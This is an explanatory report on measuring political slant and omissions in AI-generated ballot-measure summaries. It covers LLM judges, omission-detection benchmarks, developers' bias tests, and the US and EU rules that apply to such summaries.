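The judges' ratings matched exactly only 24% of the time but were within one point of each other 88% of the time. An auditor who used only Claude would report that three quarters of the articles were biased, while one who used only DeepSeek would report 13%. Yet all four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, so comparisons between two sets of texts seem safer than absolute rates. Vlahos and colleagues didn't check the ratings against people's, so the judges could share a bias that comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal.

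In the *Polistemics* study, the judges agreed closely on whether a response praised or criticized a party but less on whether it softened the party's language. When Peters and colleagues repeated the judging, the verdicts on softening were inconsistent in about 18% of cases. The researchers had no human ratings to show which verdicts were right.

Bias ratings also depend on how bias is defined. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people and four models rate 300 news articles from 1 to 6 under different definitions. People's average rating for biased language was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. For political bias, the choice among three definitions changed people's average rating by at most 0.19 points and the models' ratings by 0.37 to 0.76.

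An instruction such as "rate this summary for bias" is too vague. A judge will probably be more consistent if the auditor asks whether the summary mentions the senior discount, how many words it uses to describe the tax, and whether "divert" is a neutral verb. People should still check a sample of the answers.

### Detecting omissions automatically

A different approach is to ask a model directly whether a text misleads by omission. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from news previews, which are the headlines and images people see on social media before they open an article. A model described what a reader would believe after seeing the preview, then after reading the full article. If the two descriptions differed substantially, the preview counted as misleading. This automates the audit's last step.

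The researchers then tested whether other models could identify the misleading previews, which made up half of the sample.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with extended reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B trained for this task | 88% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 76% | 4% |

The last two models have the same overall accuracy, 86%, but they make different kinds of errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ballot summaries are misleading. The largest model would catch 76 of them and wrongly flag 36 fair ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be right. The specially trained model would catch 88 but wrongly flag 144, so only 38% of its warnings would be right. The specially trained model would suit an audit in which people review every warning, while the largest model would be better for warning voters automatically.

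These figures are probably too optimistic for ballot measures. Li and colleagues kept only the previews that two other models agreed on, which removed many of the difficult cases. But they tested only downloadable models, and the best commercial ones might do better.

The rule for correcting headlines would suit ballot summaries well. A corrected headline could be at most three words longer than the original, so the problem couldn't be solved by writing a much longer text.

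Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, public claims that fact-checkers had investigated, with brief context but not the full evidence. The models could often work out what a reader would conclude from a claim, but they had much more trouble identifying how it misled, for example through exaggeration, omission or an unsupported inference. Omissions were particularly difficult, understandably, because a model can't recognize that a fact is missing if it has never seen the fact. In an audit, the list of material facts would supply the facts those models lacked.

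### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses paired prompts, which request the same task from opposite political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay in favor of voter ID laws, and the other for an essay against them. A model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the chatbot refused either request.

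Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on six models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The gaps among the top four are too small to mean much, and newer models have since replaced all six.

A high score on this test doesn't guarantee a fair summary. Someone who asks "What does Measure A do?" hasn't taken a side, so the request has no opposite to compare it with. A model could write equally good essays for and against the measure and still leave the senior discount out of every neutral summary. This may partly explain why Claude did well on Anthropic's test while Forum AI found that Claude's neutrality failures mostly leaned left. The two tests also used different questions, judges and versions of Claude.

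OpenAI's test is closer to the problem because it checks for asymmetric coverage, but its scores need a reference point. According to My Weird Prompts' *Are Political Bias Benchmarks Actually Measuring Anything?*, even the answers that OpenAI wrote as models of objectivity didn't get a perfect score of zero. Comparing a chatbot's score with theirs is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero. GPT-5's improvement over earlier models is also a useful comparison, since the questions and the grader were the same.

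A developer's own test is most useful for tracking such changes. The company can test a model before release, find out which stage of training caused a slant and try again. But it chooses the questions, the definition of bias and usually the grader, and it can train a model to do well on its own test without making it fairer elsewhere. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, called this "grading their own homework", according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

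Outside audits need checking too. Forum AI built its own judges, which it says agree with its experts 86% of the time. Anthropic responded to the results by asking to review the underlying data, and the Star reports that the other three companies didn't comment. Both kinds of test would be more convincing if their owners published the questions, answers and grading instructions. An outside auditor could also keep some measures secret until after the test so developers couldn't prepare for them.

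### Whether the auditor's politics come back in

A skeptic could object that the audit, like the summary, depends on a political judgment, because someone has to decide that the senior discount is more important than the grocery exemption.

The objection is partly right, but an auditor can measure how much the weights matter. Suppose supporters and opponents of Measure A rate the facts like this:

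| Fact | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Night buses | 5 | 3 |
| Grocery and medicine exemption | 4 | 2 |
| Ten-year limit | 3 | 2 |
| Tax increase | 3 | 5 |
| Council's power over revenue | 2 | 4 |
| End of senior discount | 2 | 5 |

A weighted selection score is the share of the favorable facts' total weight that appears in the summary, minus the same share for the adverse facts. With the supporters' ratings as weights, the favorable summary scores 12/12 − 3/7 = 0.57. With the opponents' ratings, it scores 7/7 − 5/14 = 0.64. The hostile summary scores −0.58 and −0.57. Both summaries are slanted under either side's ratings. No set of positive weights could change the sign of either summary's score, because each summary leaves out facts on only one side.

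The weights matter more when a summary omits something from both sides. For example, a draft that leaves out the grocery exemption and the senior discount scores −0.05 with the supporters' ratings and 0.07 with the opponents', so each side could call the draft slightly unfair to it. A more useful conclusion is that the draft omits two facts that many people consider important. An auditor shouldn't call it slanted in either direction.

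There is also some evidence that raters' politics have less influence than one might expect. Wessel and colleagues found that political orientation shifted bias ratings by no more than 0.10 points on the six-point scale, less than the choice of definition did. But those participants were rating news articles, and people may be less impartial about a tax they will have to pay.

A more serious problem is that the list may omit a fact neither campaign wants to discuss. Suppose both sides rely on the votes of bus drivers, and Measure A would change the drivers' overtime rules. Supporters and opponents might both leave this off the list, and a summary that omitted it could still get a perfect selection score. The risk would be lower if a budget analyst and a few randomly chosen voters helped write the list. Publishing the list and the ratings with the results would also help. A reader who thinks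 the grocery exemption deserves a 5 could then change the rating and recalculate the score.

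## Which laws and company rules apply to AI summaries

If an audit shows that a summary of Measure A is slanted, whether anyone has to correct it depends mostly on who published it. Suppose a city attorney uses AI to draft a favorable summary for the official voter guide, and the same wording appears in a chatbot's answer to a voter and on the "Yes on A" campaign's website. Different rules apply in each case.

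| Publisher | Who answers for slant | Main US rule | Main EU-wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | The official | State law on ballot wording | A label, unless a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| AI company | Usually nobody, unless the company misled customers about its product | Consumer-protection law, on a reading that the FTC proposed in 2026 | Extra duties from December 2027 if the company intends the chatbot to influence votes |
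| Campaign | The campaign, mainly to voters | Almost none for true statements | The same extra duties for a chatbot built to persuade |

### Officials who draft with AI

None of the eight state standards for ballot wording depends on how the author produced the words. An attorney general who pasted a chatbot's title into the voter guide would be as responsible for it as for any other title. Opponents would sue the attorney general, not the chatbot's developer, and the judge would apply the usual tests for accuracy and prejudice.

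The use of AI could still weaken the official's defense. Courts defer to these officials partly because the law gives them the job of choosing among many accurate descriptions, and an official who accepted a chatbot's first draft has arguably made no choice. A prompt such as "Write a title that will worry older voters" would also be good evidence of an intent to prejudice. The judge in the Proposition 39 case might not have considered it, though, having treated the Attorney General's own earlier title as irrelevant.

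Bill summaries have less protection because ballot-title laws don't cover them. Representative Luna's office broke no House rule when it filed a chatbot's summary of an amendment.

### Why ballot-title law doesn't cover private descriptions

A ballot title is the state's own text, and voters see it as they vote. The state can tell its officers how to write it, but has much less power over how a newspaper, a company or a neighbor describes the same measure, because the First Amendment protects their speech.

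That protection is strongest for political speech. A law against the "Yes on A" campaign's summary would punish true statements about a public vote because of what the campaign chose to stress. Courts would very probably strike it down, and nearly every campaign flyer would violate it. Opponents can respond by telling voters about the senior discount themselves. Whether a person or a model wrote the campaign's text makes little difference, since the campaign chose to publish it.

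A chatbot's answer to a voter is a harder case because nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentences. One could argue that the company therefore isn't expressing a view, but it did choose the training and instructions that shaped the answer. A restriction on chatbots would also affect users' interest in receiving political information, even if the answers weren't the company's speech.

### Consumer-protection law and political slant

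The FTC judges whether an ad is deceptive by the net impression it gives. In July 2026, the agency proposed a policy statement under which companies that distort their AI systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological goals could be deceiving consumers, which federal law already forbids (FTC, 2026). The deception would be about the product, because users reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful and accurate answers, and a company that secretly gives it another aim has sold them something different. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's view that such steering is likely to deceive "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications".

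The proposal would most clearly apply to a company that secretly trained its chatbot to favor transit taxes. It would fit poorly if the chatbot left out Measure A's senior discount only because the clause was in the middle of a long document, since nobody steered the answer. The proposal is therefore narrower than the FTC's general test for deception, which doesn't require intent.

A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that truthful statements about what a model is for may prevent deception. A chatbot openly marketed as pro-transit could presumably give the favorable summary to anyone who asked.

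The proposal has little enforcement behind it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The real one was an ordinary advertising dispute over a company's misleading claims that its conversational tool could replace humans.

The think tank TechFreedom (2026) objects that the FTC hasn't explained how the First Amendment would allow such cases. The agency has traditionally policed commercial speech, which does "no more than propose a commercial transaction" and gets less protection than other speech. The objection is stronger the closer a case comes to judging the summary itself. The FTC could probably punish a company for claiming "Our chatbot has no political bias" if the company knew that was false, because the claim helps sell a product. Its position would be weaker against a summary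 that says "Measure A funds night buses on 12 routes," which doesn't sell anything.

### Rules for AI that the federal government buys

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and objective when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

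The order applies only to federal purchasing. Its opening section calls for caution about regulating how models work when companies sell them to private customers. Its definition of an agency covers only the federal executive branch, so the order doesn't apply to the Congressional Research Service's bill summaries or to a state attorney general's ballot titles. It could still affect what voters read if companies adjust the models they sell to everyone in order to keep federal customers.

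*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the order. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor then pays to remove the system. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

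The memo requires agencies to request only four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a document describing the model or its data, user guides, and a channel for complaints. Each agency decides whether to also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. An agency could therefore buy a model to summarize legislation without seeing evidence of how evenly the model treats the two parties. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable.

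Neither principle clearly covers an accidental omission. The ban on partisan judgments applies to those that developers build in intentionally. The objectivity requirement is broad enough to cover a summary that leaves out a senior discount, but it gives no method for finding such omissions.

### The EU's category for election influence

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems with high-risk uses to go through a risk assessment before they can enter the EU market. Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III classifies as high-risk any system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote in one. The full wording, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign.

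These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), sets the new date at December 2, 2027. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

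Intent matters more here than in most of the tests for misleading summaries. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which it released in May, explain that a system must be directed toward electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". Whether it changes any votes is irrelevant. Local referendums count, so if Measure A were on the ballot in a European city, the draft would probably treat these systems as follows:

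| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot that talks voters into supporting Measure A | Yes |
| A tool that drafts campaign leaflets for staff to review and distribute | No, because voters don't use it directly |
| A tool that suggests more persuasive wording for a leaflet people have already written | In principle yes, but it could qualify for an exemption |
| A general chatbot that gives only neutral facts about the vote | No |
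| A general chatbot with no safeguards against influencing voters | Possibly |

The same favorable summary could therefore come from a high-risk system or an unregulated one. A voter would be no better informed by reading it in a leaflet than by getting it from the campaign's chatbot. The distinction makes more sense for long conversations, since a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can answer each voter's objections.

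General chatbots are the most important and least clear case. The draft excludes those with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral, factual content about elections. Its examples of neutral content include voting procedures, the legal framework and links to parties' websites, but not descriptions of what a referendum proposal would do, which could also be neutral and factual. The draft has no test for whether such a description is neutral, so a chatbot that omitted the senior discount in every answer might still qualify for the exclusion.

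The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the idea that a chatbot without safeguards could count as high-risk, but complains that the Commission's draft guidelines make it hard to find. The group wants the Commission to state which safeguards are enough. The group expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Labels on AI text in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also label it as AI-generated. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) give the example of a newspaper that posts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

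The labeling rule for published text has two exceptions that exclude most of the summaries relevant here. It doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot generates for a single user, and the same reasoning would apply to an answer to a voter's question about Measure A. It also doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, not just check the spelling, and the guidelines require fact-checking at a minimum.

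The favorable summary of Measure A would pass a fact-check, so a city official or newspaper editor could publish it without a label and still comply with Article 50. Even with a label, readers would learn only that AI wrote the text, not that older riders lose their discount.

Other EU laws could apply, including one on political advertising and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *LLM Civic Discourse* reports that an alliance of nonprofits and media companies has complained to European regulators that Google's AI answers violate the Digital Services Act.

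### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Few binding rules apply, so a voter who asks a chatbot about a measure depends mainly on the developer's own standards. For example, OpenAI states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", according to *LLM Civic Discourse*. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents about how their models should behave (OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution).

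Outsiders can check some of this by running paired tests on a chatbot and counting the missing facts. Anthropic has also released the code for its even-handedness test, so other researchers can rerun it or add their own questions. These checks show how a model answers particular prompts at a particular time.

Outside testers can't show why a slant exists or whether it will be there next month. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites long-term monitoring that found unannounced changes in how AI companies moderate politically sensitive topics, and an index in which the companies' transparency has declined. Outside testers also don't see the answers ordinary users get, which may depend on earlier conversations. A federal agency can request a vendor's system prompt and bias tests, but a voter has no similar right.

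If a company promises that its model will not try to mislead anyone, a summary that omits the senior discount doesn't prove that the company broke the promise, because the omission may have been accidental. A promise about results would be easier to check. For example, a company could promise to include every fact on a published list of material facts whenever a user asks for a full summary of a statewide measure.

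Voluntary promises can have some legal force in the United States. If a company advertises its chatbot as unbiased while knowingly slanting it, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive without having to define a perfectly neutral summary.

### Whether the law should require more

The European Partnership for Democracy argues for clearer duties, citing growing evidence that people use chatbots in elections and that chatbots can influence how they vote. On its view, waiting for companies to regulate themselves leaves them in control of a public function. Voters can't see the instructions behind an answer, and a company that discovers a slant in its own tests has no general duty to tell them. The binding duties most relevant to summaries would require companies to disclose any political goal in a chatbot's instructions, submit to outside audits, and link to the full text of a measure.

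Opponents mainly worry about who would decide what counts as balanced. An official with that power could call accurate criticism of the government biased. *LLM Civic Discourse* reports that some leading civil society figures also fear future laws that would ban models from discussing controversial subjects such as abortion. Even a milder law could lead models to avoid such subjects, because refusing to answer is the safest way for a company to comply. The EU's draft guidelines already treat a refusal to give voting advice as an adequate safeguard.

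Recent US policy gives this worry some support. The 2025 executive order requires neutrality but describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. In 2026 the FTC suggested that Colorado's AI law pushes companies to change their models' answers to serve the state's ideological goals. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* replies that the agency wrongly treats attempts to reduce discrimination as a loss of accuracy. Each side thinks it is protecting accuracy from the other's politics. A regulator would have to choose between them, and a Democratic administration could make the opposite choice.

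The objection applies less to some duties than to others. Requiring a link to the official text involves almost no judgment about balance, but it probably wouldn't help much, since few participants in Burnett and Kogan's experiment clicked such a link. Disclosure would be more useful when a chatbot has a hidden goal, though it wouldn't correct an unintended slant. With a line such as "The Yes on A campaign provides this chatbot," voters would know to expect advocacy, and officials could check whether the line is true.

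Audits could find that kind of slant, but someone has to choose which facts are material. A law that let a government agency make that choice would give the agency much of the power that opponents fear. A more limited law could require large developers to give independent auditors access and let them publish their questions, lists of material facts and results, without setting a passing score. Voters, journalists and both campaigns could see which facts a chatbot tends to leave out, and no official would have to declare any summary neutral. Companies might still object on free-speech grounds to being forced to take part.
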